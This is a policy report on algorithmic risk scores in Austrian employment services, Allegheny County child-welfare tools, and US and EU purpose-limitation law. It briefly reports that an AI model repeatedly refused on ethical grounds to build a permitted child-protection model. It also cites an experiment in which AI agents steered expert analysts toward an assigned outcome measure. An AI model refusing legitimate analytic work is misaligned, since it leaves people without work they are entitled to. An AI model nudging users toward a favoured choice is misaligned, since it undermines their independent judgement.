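In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Doris Allhutter and colleagues (2020) audited the design using documents that the service and its contractor had released. The published example of the model gave a woman about 13% lower odds of finding work than an otherwise identical man. A man with a 68% chance would be in the top group, while a matching woman would have a 65% chance and be in the middle group. Caring for a dependant lowered the odds further, but only for women. Being over 50 rather than under 30 halved the odds, as did having a health impairment.

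These penalties can increase help as well as reduce it. A woman who drops from the top group to the middle one becomes eligible for more training, but someone who drops from the middle group to the lowest loses access to most of it. The people most likely to be in the lowest group were those whom employers had turned away most often, so the forecast made past discrimination by employers a reason for the state to spend less on the same people.

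The service's head, Johannes Kopf, argued that the model only described the labour market as it was. The service also said that its advisers would make the final decision, that people with poor prospects needed a different kind of support, and that it had a separate target for spending on women. Allhutter and colleagues replied that advisers with little time for each client would tend to accept the computer's grouping. They traced the project to pressure to cut costs.

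Some of the service's reasoning resembles that of Athey and her colleagues, who found that reminders worked best on students with middling prospects. But Athey's team sent the reminders at random, which let them measure the effect. The Austrian model forecast who would find work, not whom a course would help. Expensive courses may rarely lead to jobs for the lowest group, but the forecast is not evidence of that.

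In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority ordered the service not to start using the system in January 2021, on the grounds that the system had no adequate legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that order in December 2020, but the Supreme Administrative Court annulled that ruling in December 2023 and sent the case back. It held that the lower court had to establish how far the forecast would determine the advisers' decisions in practice, because European law restricts decisions that a computer in effect makes alone.

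### Removal from home as a measure of harm

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. State law already requires them to investigate reports of abuse or severe neglect. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20. The county has described what the score predicts in different ways. One page describes it as a later foster care placement (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). The county's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

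The model learned from records of children whom the county removed from home, so "risk of removal" describes its prediction more accurately than "risk of harm". The difference matters because a child can suffer harm that nobody notices, and a county can remove a child who might have been safe at home if the family had got help with the rent.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) responds to the objection that the tool merely predicts the system's own decisions by pointing out that a judge orders each placement after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. This is a partial answer, since judges rule only on the cases that the agency brings to them. The county has better evidence from hospital data, which show that 0.65% of children with the highest score went to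 hospital for self-harm or attempted suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest. The score therefore reflects some real danger as well as the agency's habits.

Version 1 also predicted whether someone would report the family again if the county did not investigate. The county dropped this target in 2018. High scores on it were less closely related to serious abuse. Black children are also most over-represented at the reporting stage, so a model trained on new reports would have given them higher scores.

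The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the county's data and model weights and published an audit in 2023. *The Devil is in the Details* argues that the developers made policy through choices that looked technical. One was to show the screener a single result for the household, based on the highest score, even though the model scores each child. In the ACLU's example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old, whose score is low, but the household gets a high-risk label because of the teenager's score. That label leads to an investigation by default, although a supervisor can override it.

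When the auditors applied this rule to past reports, 33% of Black households got the high-risk label, compared with 20% of other households. The gap was much smaller when they scored children individually. Family size alone did not explain the household gap, because Black households got higher scores on average than other households with the same number of children.

A second choice was which records to include. In 27% of reports about Black households, someone in the family had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of reports about other households. The auditors retrained the model without these records and checked how often it ranked a child who was later removed from home above one who was not. The figure fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%. Leaving out records of mental health and addiction treatment also made almost no difference. When two versions of a model are equally accurate,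 the choice between them has to be made on other grounds, and it determines which families come under suspicion.

The ACLU says it asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published. The county had responded to similar criticism in 2022. When reporters asked about earlier research on racial disparities, officials called the research "hypothetical" and said social workers could always override the tool, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*.

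A research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) argues that the tool reduces racial disparities, but it does not cite the ACLU's audit. It relies partly on a 2023 study by Katherine Rittenhouse and two of the tool's developers. They found that, among the highest-risk reports, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the county introduced the tool. Stanford researchers hired by the county also found that the gaps shrank, although they estimated a smaller effect on investigations.

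The ACLU and the county may both be right, because they measured different things. The ACLU compared the tool's scores with the scores other designs would have produced, while the county compared its decisions with those its staff had made without a tool. Screeners do not always follow the score, and an early study found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations.

The county's first evaluation found that the gap in opened cases had narrowed mainly because staff identified more high-risk white children. This is good if an opened case brings a family help, but less so if it mainly puts more families under supervision. The studies of racial gaps cannot show which is true. In its 2024 review, the county still listed the tool's effect on child safety among the things it planned to evaluate.

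### When past help hides the risk

Scores for choosing whom to help often have another problem, called decision dependency. The outcomes in old records depend partly on what the agency did at the time. If a nurse kept a man out of hospital last year, his record shows low costs, and a model trained on it will learn that people like him do not need a nurse.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) formalizes the problem, with child protection as one of its examples. X is what the agency knows about a child when a report comes in. T is 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if it did not, and Y is 1 if somebody reported the child again within six months and 0 otherwise. Y(0) is what Y would have been without an investigation. The screener wants to know E[Y(0) | X], the average of Y(0) among children with the same X. A model trained on all the old records instead estimates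 E[Y | X], the average of Y after the decisions screeners made.

In this invented example, the agency has investigated 80% of reports about two kinds of family.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new report without an investigation | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of a new report after an investigation | 10% | 20% |
| Chance in all the records | 16% | 20% |

Family A's 16% is (80% × 10%) + (20% × 40%). A model trained on all the records would rank B above A, although A faces twice the risk without a visit and only A benefits from one. A screener who followed this model would stop visiting the families that visits helped.

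One remedy is to train the model only on the cases that the agency did not investigate, which gives 40% for A and 20% for B. This requires E[Y | X, T = 0] to equal E[Y(0) | X]. For that, the agency must have left some families of each kind alone, and those families must have been like the ones it investigated in every way that affects the outcome but is not recorded in X. If screeners skipped families who sounded calm on the phone, and the data do not record this, the model will underestimate the danger to the families they investigated.

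The target Allegheny dropped, a new report if the county did not investigate, was close to this quantity. The target it kept is removal after an investigation, which the model learned to predict from children whom the county had investigated. A screener deciding whether to investigate needs a different prediction. If a visit and some practical help allowed a family to stay together, the data show no removal, and the model gives similar families a lower score. The county had good reasons for preferring removal, since new reports are a poor measure of harm, but that choice introduced this problem.

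Analysts increasingly ask AI systems to write the code for such models, and Zhang and Coston tested whether these systems detect the problem. In examples from child protection, care management and job training, they described a data set to 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic and asked for a predictive model. Each language model answered every version of the request 30 times.

Without guidance, none of the six models tested in August 2026 produced code that handled the problem in child protection or care management. Five newer models, tested in September, did so in 23% of the child-protection answers, 2% of the care-management answers, and 78% of the job-training answers. Zhang and Coston suspect that the job-training rate was higher because those data are well known to researchers who study this problem.

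The newer models often identified the problem without fixing it. In 57% of the child-protection answers, the explanation included the fact that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. Most of those answers did include a warning that the forecast did not estimate the risk without services. The warning helps an analyst who reads it, but not a screener who later sees only the score.

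Telling the models exactly what to predict, what to assume and how to train the predictive model raised the rate of correct code to 99–100% in every setting. The newer models needed less detail. They gave correct answers 1,345 times out of 1,350 when the request explained in ordinary language how the service affected outcomes and when staff would use the forecast.

Zhang and Coston judged the code without running it, and two of their three data sets were synthetic. Another AI model did most of the marking, although in one check its marks for the code matched an author's in 104 of 105 cases. A bigger worry is that analysts may not question what the AI proposes. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

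Even the correct code leaves the first problem unsolved. In the care-management example, it predicts what a patient would cost without a nurse. Because it still predicts cost, Black patients would probably still score lower than other patients with the same illnesses.

### Declining to predict

Sometimes it is best not to predict anything. In Zhang and Coston's study, one of the OpenAI models declined 43 times to build the child-protection model because of ethical concerns. Some researchers have tried to turn this kind of judgement into a rule.

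Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used a long-running American survey to predict children's outcomes at age 15 from data collected up to age 9. For each outcome, they asked whether a prediction could foreseeably harm many people and whether it could help many. If they foresaw no such harm, they predicted the outcome. If they foresaw harm but no help, the default was not to predict it. If they foresaw both, the default was to predict it after a discussion that considered any existing rules that might limit the harm.

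They dropped two outcomes on these grounds: whether the teenager had ever liked a girl as more than a friend, and whether the teenager had ever liked a boy that way. A model that predicts sexual orientation could be dangerous, and they could see no matching benefit. They based their decisions on conditions in the United States in 2022 and expect such judgements to change over time.

The rule is clear and easy to apply, but it would stop very few of the systems this report covers. Forecasts of illness, dropping out or being shot can both harm and help, so the default would be to make them. Cantrell and colleagues themselves went on to predict how often a teenager sold drugs and whether a school had suspended or expelled them, which a sheriff might want to know as much as a youth worker would. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang and colleagues propose a stricter approach,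 under which developers must justify using predictions about individuals to make decisions about them.

Low accuracy might be another reason to decline. Cantrell and colleagues predicted 484 outcomes, and the typical model explained 3% of the variation. For 31% of the outcomes, their chosen model did no better than guessing the average for everyone. Models with more recent data can do better, as Impact Pro does with medical costs. But even a weak forecast can be useful to an owner who wants to exclude people, as it would have been at Mount St. Mary's.

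Better targets would not restrain such an owner either. An insurer that is free to refuse applicants could use a forecast of illness to find sick people it had missed because their bills were low. It could use a forecast of people's risk if they get no help to find those who would then cost the most.

A forecast of how much a nurse would help someone is less useful to an insurer that wants to exclude people, because a patient whom a nurse could help a lot may be cheap or expensive to insure. But the insurer would still have the records and could train a second model on them to predict cost.

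## Design documents: limiting who sees a score and how long it lasts

Besides choosing what a model predicts, its owner can limit who sees the score, how much detail they see and how long anyone keeps it. Allegheny County has published unusually detailed plans for such limits on a score it uses to offer help to parents of new babies. A separate screening tool predicts which children the county will remove from home. The Department of Human Services (DHS) makes the offers of help and also runs child protection.

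### A score for every newborn

The county planned the programme as Allegheny Babies and Families and launched it as Hello Baby in September 2020. Any family with a new baby can use a helpline and other basic support, and a model's score determines which families are offered more. In the original design, Healthy Start, a community agency, contacts families with the highest 5% of scores and offers them a social worker and a second helper until the child turns three. A neighbourhood Family Center contacts the next 25%. Parents can refuse all of it.

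*Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) describes a model trained on children born between 2012 and 2015. It predicts whether the county will remove a baby from home before the age of three, using 59 items from birth, child-welfare, court, housing and homelessness records. In a test on 13,155 births, the 5% of children with the highest scores included 54.1% of those the county later removed. The county removed 20% of that group, compared with 1.8% of all children.

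Those figures could tempt an official to use the score for investigations. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023), in about half of the cases in which abuse or neglect killed or nearly killed a small child, nobody had reported the family beforehand. The screening tool can't find these families because it scores only those who have been reported, but Hello Baby's model scores every newborn whose parents don't opt out. After a child's death, an official could propose sending investigators to every family in the top 5%, although about four in five of those visits would go to families whose baby the county would not have removed by age three.

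### Veale's proposals

Before the launch, the county commissioned ethics reviews from outside researchers. Most of the controls that follow appear in *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, an April 2019 draft by Michael Veale, who studies digital regulation. The county says in its programme guide, *What is Hello Baby?*, that it has changed the design since then.

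Veale wanted the county to pledge to use the score only for voluntary, supportive services. An investigation uses the power of the state against a private person, even if the score is only part of the reason for it. He accepted that voluntary help, like any protective service, also puts families in contact with people who may report them, so he asked the county to check whether families with high scores ended up under more surveillance.

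In the plan Veale reviewed, the score was the only way into the most intensive help. He recommended at least one other route that relied on a professional's judgement. A model can miss a family that has just moved to the county and has no records there, and some parents don't want the county to search their records. Having another route also gives some privacy to the families who accept help. If only families with a score of 20 can get a service, anyone who knows that a family uses it also knows the family's score.

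At the time, a family needed a score of at least 15 to get an offer. The county's staff did not need to distinguish a 3 from a 12, so Veale suggested that the software replace every score below 15 with "Ineligible" as soon as it calculated the score. Researchers who needed the numbers could keep them in a separate system. He called this only a light barrier against function creep.

The county would keep scores above the threshold longer, but Veale wanted it to delete them once no standard procedure required them. Parents might fear that the score would become a "black mark" on their file, and the county could more easily reassure them if the score no longer existed. If staff needed a reminder to approach a family again after it dropped out, a note that the family was a priority would be enough, because nobody would need to know whether the score had been 15 or 20.

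A later director could reverse any of these policies, so Veale also asked the county to look for a way to bind itself publicly, perhaps through a contract or declaration. He wanted the commitment to be as binding as possible and its main terms to be public. Outsiders should be able to challenge breaches, and the county should not be able to change the commitment without announcing it. Europe has a general legal rule of purpose limitation, but Veale thought Pennsylvania might have no equivalent.

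### Why deleting the score is not enough

Veale himself identified the main weakness of deleting scores. The county's models are deterministic, so the same records always produce the same score, and anyone who has the model and a family's record can calculate a deleted score again.

Suppose a model adds 0.9 if a mother has stayed in a homeless shelter and 0.6 for each time somebody has reported her family in the past three years. A mother with a shelter stay and two reports gets 2.1, which the county's cut-offs convert to a score of 20. If the county deletes that score, an analyst can add up the same numbers a year later and get 20 again. The analyst can also include any new reports, which will make the result more useful to an investigator than the deleted score.

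The county has good reasons to keep both the model and the records. An auditor needs the old model to check how it behaved, and staff need the records to run other services. To make deletion effective, the county would also have to restrict:

- the software that runs the model, including old versions and the cut-offs that turn its output into a score
- the linked records, and the identifiers that match one person across birth, court and shelter data
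- permission to run the model, so that nobody can score a family without a recorded reason
- traces of the score, such as referral lists, tier labels, notes on who declined and backup copies
- the training data, because an analyst could use it to build a similar model after the county had destroyed the first one

Restricting the linked records matters most here, because the county gives the model's weights to anyone who asks. Hello Baby's model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability, so it is easy to rebuild. Veale had encouraged the county to publish its models so that outsiders could check them. Sharing the weights makes it easier to catch a bad model, but also removes one obstacle to recomputing a score.

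Being able to recompute scores also weakens the argument for keeping them. Researchers need the low scores to count the children the model missed, but they can recompute those scores later if they have the model and a copy of the records from the time of scoring.

### What a coarser score still reveals

A score that sorts families into 20 equal groups carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the county keeps only three labels, a label carries about 1.1 bits on average.

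| Label | Share of families | Information in the label |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | 70% | 0.5 bits |
| 15 to 19 | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| 20 | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| Average | | 1.1 bits |

Suppose 5% of families receive each score from 1 to 20, and an agency stores only whether a score is 1–14, 15–19 or 20. The stored label carries an average of (0.70 × 0.51) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.05 × 4.32), or about 1.1 bits of information, compared with 4.32 bits for the original score. An official who later wanted to rank families for another purpose could no longer tell a 3 from a 12, or a 15 from a 19. But the label "20" still reveals the exact score, so coarsening protects the 70% of families in the lowest group well and does nothing for the 5% who have the most to fear from a new use.

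The service a family is referred to reveals a similar amount about its score. Under the 2020 rules, families the model referred to Healthy Start had a score of 20, and those it referred to a Family Center had at least 15. By 2023 the county was referring families with the top 20% of scores, which would put the minimum at 17.

Other ways into the programme make this inference less certain, though perhaps not by much. Suppose three-quarters of Healthy Start's families come through the model and have a 20% chance of losing their child, while the rest come through hospitals and have a 5% chance. A caseworker who knows only that a family uses Healthy Start would put its chance at about 16%, nine times the county average. The hospital route would weaken the inference more if it brought in many families at ordinary risk. But Tara Law, who does outreach for the programme, said in the county's 2023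 update that hospital workers were identifying many of the same high-need families as the model.

### What the county adopted

Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) contains the county's reply to each recommendation.

| Veale's proposal | The county's position in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Supportive, voluntary use only | Agreed: the score decides only which services a family can have |
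| Another way in | Agreed: hospitals and other partners can refer families |
| "Ineligible" below the threshold | Partly: service providers get no record of these families, but analysts keep the scores |
| Deletion after use | No: analysts keep the scores permanently for research and validation |
| Coarser scores | Mostly: providers learn only which service a family qualifies for |
| Binding public pledge | Deferred to a Pittsburgh task force on public algorithms |

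Allegheny County DHS gave parents a different account in its *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), which said that the model's information "will not be kept on file either electronically or in hard copy". This is true of the case-management system that outreach workers use, but parents would naturally take it to apply to all of the county's records.

The county also told parents that nothing would show that a family had been referred through the model, but Vaithianathan and her colleagues described a flag on each of the model's referrals so that the worker would know where it came from. Allegheny County DHS (2020) gave staff a script for telling parents that staff received only a list of names, phone numbers and addresses. According to the model's developers, the electronic referral also included dates of birth and Social Security numbers.

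The referral system doesn't expose a family's exact score, but it can still create a record that counts against them. Allegheny County's *Hello Baby Implementation Guide* (2022) instructed Family Center staff to mark a referral "Not Interested" if they couldn't reach the family in three attempts, after leaving a welcome bag. A child-protection worker who saw that entry might think the parents had turned down help, when staff had only failed to reach them.

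The opt-out has a similar gap. After the county mails parents a card, they have 20 days to stop it from using their records in the model. If they miss the deadline, the county runs the model. NCCPR (2019), a group that campaigns against the unnecessary removal of children, had complained that the county said nothing about erasing a score when a parent opted out late. The 2020 documents let these parents refuse the services but describe no way to have the score erased.

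When Veale asked for a binding pledge, the county told him that the task force would examine the question, and it told parents that it was committed to his recommendation. It then pledged to use the model only for voluntary supportive services "as described here and updated over time". The terms are public, as Veale wanted, but outsiders have no way to enforce them, and "updated over time" leaves the county free to rewrite them. In 2022 NCCPR was still quoting Veale's proposal for a legally binding declaration in its criticism of the programme.

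The policy appears to be much the same now. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully operational model that the county runs six weeks after a birth. The county's web page, *Hello Baby*, still links to the 2020 answers for parents and the reply to the reviewers. The programme's own website tells parents that Allegheny County identifies eligible families "through assessments and community referrals", a phrase that barely suggests a predictive model.

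In September 2023 the county began using a version of the model that needs no birth records. This lets staff contact families sooner, but it may also make the model easier to run on a family at other times.

### Whether the barriers hold

Organisations commonly use four kinds of barrier to stop sensitive data being used for other purposes. In purpose-based access, the software checks why somebody wants a record as well as who they are, so a home visitor could open the file of a family on her own list but not search for all families with a score of 20. Audit logs record who opened which file and when, so a reviewer can ask about a search that doesn't match anyone's caseload. Organisations can also put separate teams in charge of the model and the investigations. In a controlled research environment, analysts work on records without names inside a secure system, and a checker approves any tables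 before they leave the system.

Allegheny uses versions of several of these. Only analysts can see Hello Baby scores, and the county promised to audit who looks at families' service levels. Veale also mentions regular audits of ClientView, the portal where staff look up clients' records. The researchers who built the model used records with encrypted identifiers.

The county already showed its screening tool's score to call screeners but not to investigators. Veale points out that an investigator therefore couldn't tell whether a high score or the screener's own judgement had led to the investigation. This should reduce the danger that a high score leads investigators to see abuse in ambiguous evidence, though an investigator might still guess that the score was high if the allegation seemed minor.

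Separation is harder in Hello Baby because many of its families are also involved with child welfare. The county expected about 40% of the families eligible for the most intensive help to have an open child-welfare case when the baby was born. In its policy on how the services work together, Allegheny County DHS (2020) gave Healthy Start access to families' child-welfare histories through ClientView, although some residents wanted its workers to meet a family and hear its story before looking at the records. Information can also reach child welfare from home visitors, who must by law report suspected abuse. In its reply, the county acknowledged that a caseworker might infer a family's risk from the services it used, but argued that the other referral routes made this less of a problem.

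There is little published evidence on whether such barriers work. No leak of Hello Baby scores to investigators seems to have become public, but such leaks are hard for outsiders to detect. The county's page for the programme links to the ethics reviews and the methodology, but not to any audit of who has looked at the data. Chicago's police list, for example, had weak controls.

The available evaluations of Hello Baby did not directly measure whether investigators used the scores. Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou reported in *Hello Baby* (January 2026) that child-protection investigations and confirmed investigations had fallen among children born since the launch, compared with earlier years, while foster care placements had not changed. Investigations would probably have risen if investigators had been using the scores on a large scale, so this is weak evidence that they were not. But the county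 launched the programme during the pandemic, which may have changed how often people reported families. In its grant application, Allegheny County DHS (2020) had planned a randomised trial, which would have separated the programme's effect from the pandemic's.

*Hello Baby* (Lery and Benatar, 2026) found that by 2023 outreach staff had reached 79% of the families in the top tier, and that 41% of those they reached enrolled. That beat the county's goal of 30%, but more than half said no. According to the county's 2023 update, an evaluator had earlier found that clients felt safe asking for help, but parents who feared the county are probably more common among those who refused. The update also describes a mother who told hospital staff that she needed food and child care, then worried that she might lose her children for saying so.

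All four barriers work best against an employee who looks at a file without a good reason. They are much weaker against a change of policy, because the people who set the access rules can rewrite them, and an audit log would show only that staff had followed the new ones. Veale's example of function creep was a decision by the data's owner, the British government, to use school data for immigration enforcement.

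### Copies in other places

Allegheny's work attracts interest from other public agencies, and Veale worried that some would copy its models without its safeguards. One of his suggestions was that Allegheny could release its code under a licence like the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use and change a program but requires people who distribute a changed version to do so under the same licence. Allegheny would add a condition that any public body using the code must let outsiders examine how it works.

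A licence of this kind could force another agency to be open about a copied model. It would not stop that agency from using the model to choose families to investigate unless the county also banned that use. An agency could also avoid the licence by reading the published methodology and writing its own code. It would need to train its own model anyway, since Vaithianathan and her colleagues warn that a model built on Allegheny's records may be less accurate elsewhere.

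Enforcing the terms is also difficult. Veale noted that an agency that broke them would infringe the county's copyright, but he left open whether anyone other than the county could act on the breach. A family harmed by a copied model in another state might have to rely on Allegheny to sue on its behalf.

He also suggested that staff from other agencies could spend time working in Allegheny, or that several governments could develop a system together and set conditions for joining. In reply, the county promised to keep publishing its reports and sharing what it had learned through site visits, webinars and conference talks. It proposed no conditions on how other agencies could use them.

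## Laws and enforcement: rules that tie a prediction to a purpose

Allegheny County can change its pledge without lawmakers' approval, which it could not do with a statute. Lawmakers have tried several ways to limit the use of personal data, or of predictions made from it, to a particular purpose. Some of their rules control who may obtain the data but not what the holder then decides about the person. Others restrict the decision but give the person it harms little power to enforce the rules.

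### A list that includes underwriting

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs American consumer reporting agencies, which collect information about people and sell it to lenders, employers and insurers. An agency may supply a report "under the following circumstances and no other", according to GovInfo's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*. The list includes lending, hiring, court orders and "the underwriting of insurance involving the consumer". A buyer must certify its purpose and may not obtain or use a report for any purpose not on the list. PolicyRisk's *Permissible Purposes of Consumer Reports*, a copy updated in April 2026, still includes insurance underwriting.

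This kind of rule stops curious neighbours and some marketers, but it can't ensure that a score is used only to help people, because excluding people is one of the purposes Congress approved. It can even make helping people harder than excluding them. An insurer can buy a report to decide whether to turn a family down, but a charity that wanted to find families about to lose their homes and offer them rent money would usually need each family's written instructions first.

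The Act also bars an agency from giving an insurer medical information without the consumer's consent, although an applicant can hardly refuse if the insurer won't consider her unless she agrees. The Act's definition of "adverse action", reprinted by Access Reports, includes refusing or cancelling insurance or charging more for it. An insurer that takes such an action because of a report must tell the person and name the agency, so that the person can check the report for mistakes. The Supreme Court held in Safeco v. Burr (2007) that this duty also covers a new customer's first price, if the report made that price higher than it would have been without a report.

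The notice gives people a way to find out why they were refused, which women denied insurance over domestic violence often lacked. But it does not stop an insurer from acting on a correct report.

People can sue over a report that someone obtained without a permitted purpose, and a court can award them $100 to $1,000 each for a wilful violation even if they lost no money. But most courts have held that only government agencies can enforce the duty to send adverse-action notices. The Act doesn't apply when an insurer uses its own claims data to score its members, as insurers do with Impact Pro. The insurers that bought General Motors' driving data from brokers could cite a permitted purpose.

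### One rule for the nurse and the underwriter

The American health privacy rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), uses broad categories instead of a list of narrow purposes. A health insurer, doctor or hospital may use a patient's records for "treatment, payment, or health care operations" without asking the patient, according to *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The eCFR's *Definitions* page, current to August 2026, defines these categories, which together cover nearly everything that insurers in the earlier sections did with a prediction.

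| What an insurer does with its members' records | Wording in the rule | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Has a nurse call a man with heart failure | "case management and care coordination" | Operations, paragraph 1 |
| Prices his employer's policy | "underwriting, enrollment, premium rating" | Operations, paragraph 3 |
| Decides which drugs to restrict | "formulary development" | Operations, paragraph 5 |
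| Considers whether to stop paying for a nursing home | "utilization review activities" | Payment |
| Collects extra money for sicker members | "risk adjusting amounts due" | Payment |

An insurer can therefore run both of Impact Pro's models on one man's claims, and the privacy rule treats the nurse's list and the underwriter's price the same way. The insurer has to describe its uses in a general privacy notice, but it doesn't need his permission for either.

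The HIPAA Privacy Rule separates the two uses in a few places. Like the 2008 law on genetic discrimination, it bars health insurers from using genetic information for underwriting but exempts long-term care insurers, according to the text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's annotated edition. Insurers may still use the information to offer help. The underwriting ban is the only part of the rule that forbids a particular harmful use of data the insurer already holds.

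The rules on sharing records also depend on purpose. Under the provision reprinted in FindLaw's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations*, one organisation may send records to another for the purposes in the first two paragraphs of the definition of health care operations, which include case management, but not for underwriting, which is in the third. HHS's *Permitted Uses and Disclosures* (2016), a fact sheet from the federal health department, adds that the two organisations must have an appropriate relationship. These limits would matter if nurses and underwriters worked for different companies, but they make no difference when both work for the same insurer.

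According to Bricker Graydon, an insurer that receives records to price a policy, and then doesn't cover the person, may use those records only for pricing or as the law requires. The rule protects a rejected applicant from having her file reused, but as written it also stops the insurer from using the file to offer her help.

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, but they can complain to the federal health department, and state attorneys general can bring cases. A member whose insurer used her records to price her employer's policy has no violation to report, because HIPAA allows that use. The Affordable Care Act stops insurers from pricing individual policies by health, but it leaves them free to hold the data.

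Many patients distinguish between kinds of prediction that HIPAA treats alike. In late 2021, researchers surveyed American adults nationwide about how comfortable they were with six uses of predictive models in health care, and analysed 1,488 responses.

| What the model predicts | Type | Fairly or very comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke, in an emergency | Clinical | 55.8% |
| Colon cancer | Clinical | 52.3% |
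| Sepsis | Clinical | 50.6% |
| Eligibility for a kidney transplant | Clinical | 46.5% |
| Missed appointments | Administrative | 36.6% |
| Whether the patient will pay the bill | Administrative | 21.6% |

People who had experienced discrimination in health care had about half the odds of being comfortable with the administrative models. People who found their health system's privacy policies clear were more comfortable with both types of model.

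The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical models as medical devices, but a 2016 law generally excludes software for running a health care business. So government oversight is weakest for the models patients trust least.

Whether a model is clinical or administrative doesn't determine whether it helps or excludes people, though. A forecast of missed appointments can lead to a phone call, and a clinical model can keep someone from getting a kidney, which may be why the transplant model was the least popular of the four clinical models. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed.

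### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, organisations choose their own purposes for collecting personal data but must then keep to them. Article 5 requires them to collect the data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) examine these two requirements separately and find that they differ greatly in strength.

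The duty to state a purpose is weak. European regulators consider "improving user experience" too vague, but Biega and Finck think a video service could pass by saying it uses data to provide personalised recommendations. They call the requirement "essentially procedural" and largely an exercise in skilled legal drafting. An insurer could likewise announce that it collects health data to find members who need a nurse and to calculate premiums, which is specific and explicit. The purpose would still have to be legitimate, meaning it must comply with other laws, and health data need an extra legal ground such as explicit consent. But if national law lets insurers price by health, purpose limitation does little to stop an insurer that was open about doing so from the start.

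The ban on incompatible use has more force, because it applies when an organisation changes its mind. Guidance that European regulators published in 2013 asks about:

- the relationship between the old and new purposes
- the context of collection and what the person could reasonably expect
- the nature of the data and the effect of the new use on the person
- the safeguards the organisation has adopted

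Suppose a member gives a nurse her blood-sugar readings and the insurer later wants to use them to price her life policy. Under the GDPR, the new use is probably incompatible with the original purpose, because she would not have expected it, the data are sensitive, and it could cost her money. If instead the insurer collected the readings for pricing and later wants a nurse to call her, she might not have expected that either, but the GDPR's compatibility test would probably allow it because the call does her little harm and she can decline it. The GDPR comes closer than HIPAA to separating supportive from exclusionary use because its test includes the effect on the person.

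The compatibility test has several gaps. The organisation itself makes the first judgement of whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. It can skip the test if the person consents, and a government can pass a law authorising the new purpose.

Biega and Finck also suggest making the test computable by asking whether better performance at one purpose goes with better performance at the other. In their example, a shop collects ratings to recommend hiking gear and later uses them to recommend hiking clothes. The method works for shops but would fail badly for risk scores. A model that predicts next year's costs well for a nurse will also predict them well for an underwriter, so the two purposes would look compatible even though the nurse uses the prediction to help the member and the underwriter uses it to raise her price.

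Enforcement has mostly concerned simpler matters. In 2014 the Dutch authority ordered Google to stop relying on a purpose the authority considered too vague, under the law that preceded the GDPR. In 2020 the Spanish authority fined a bank that had processed a customer's data sixteen years after the relationship ended, and in 2021 the Belgian authority found against a school that had exposed parents' email addresses to one another. None of these cases involved a score first used to help people and later used to exclude them. Still, the GDPR gives people more power to act than HIPAA does. They can complain to a regulator, go to court and claim compensation, and the largest fines reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

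Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision at issue in Austria's dispute over sorting jobseekers, also directly limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. An owner therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having a person click "approve" at the end.

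### Binding the trained model

The GDPR protects personal data, but a trained model might not contain any. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by the ethicist Rainer Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier, illustrates the problem with the example of a research group at a university hospital. Psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings and anonymised medical records, which the group uses to train a model that predicts depression from speech. The patients want to improve treatment, but the group could then sell the model to an insurer, which could run it on recordings of applicants who phone its hotline.

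The GDPR applies at the beginning and end of this chain but not in the middle. The patients' recordings are personal data, so the law ties their use to a purpose. Once the researchers have anonymised the data and trained a model that reveals nobody's identity, the weights are not personal data, and the purpose does not bind anyone who gets them. When the insurer scores a caller, the score is the caller's personal data, but she can refuse consent only by giving up the policy.

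The hospital could also share the anonymised records and let the insurer train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point to reports that UK Biobank, which holds health data from volunteers, had shared anonymised data with insurance companies. In heise online's interview *AI models*, they described a company that already offers employers software to recognise depressed job applicants by voice.

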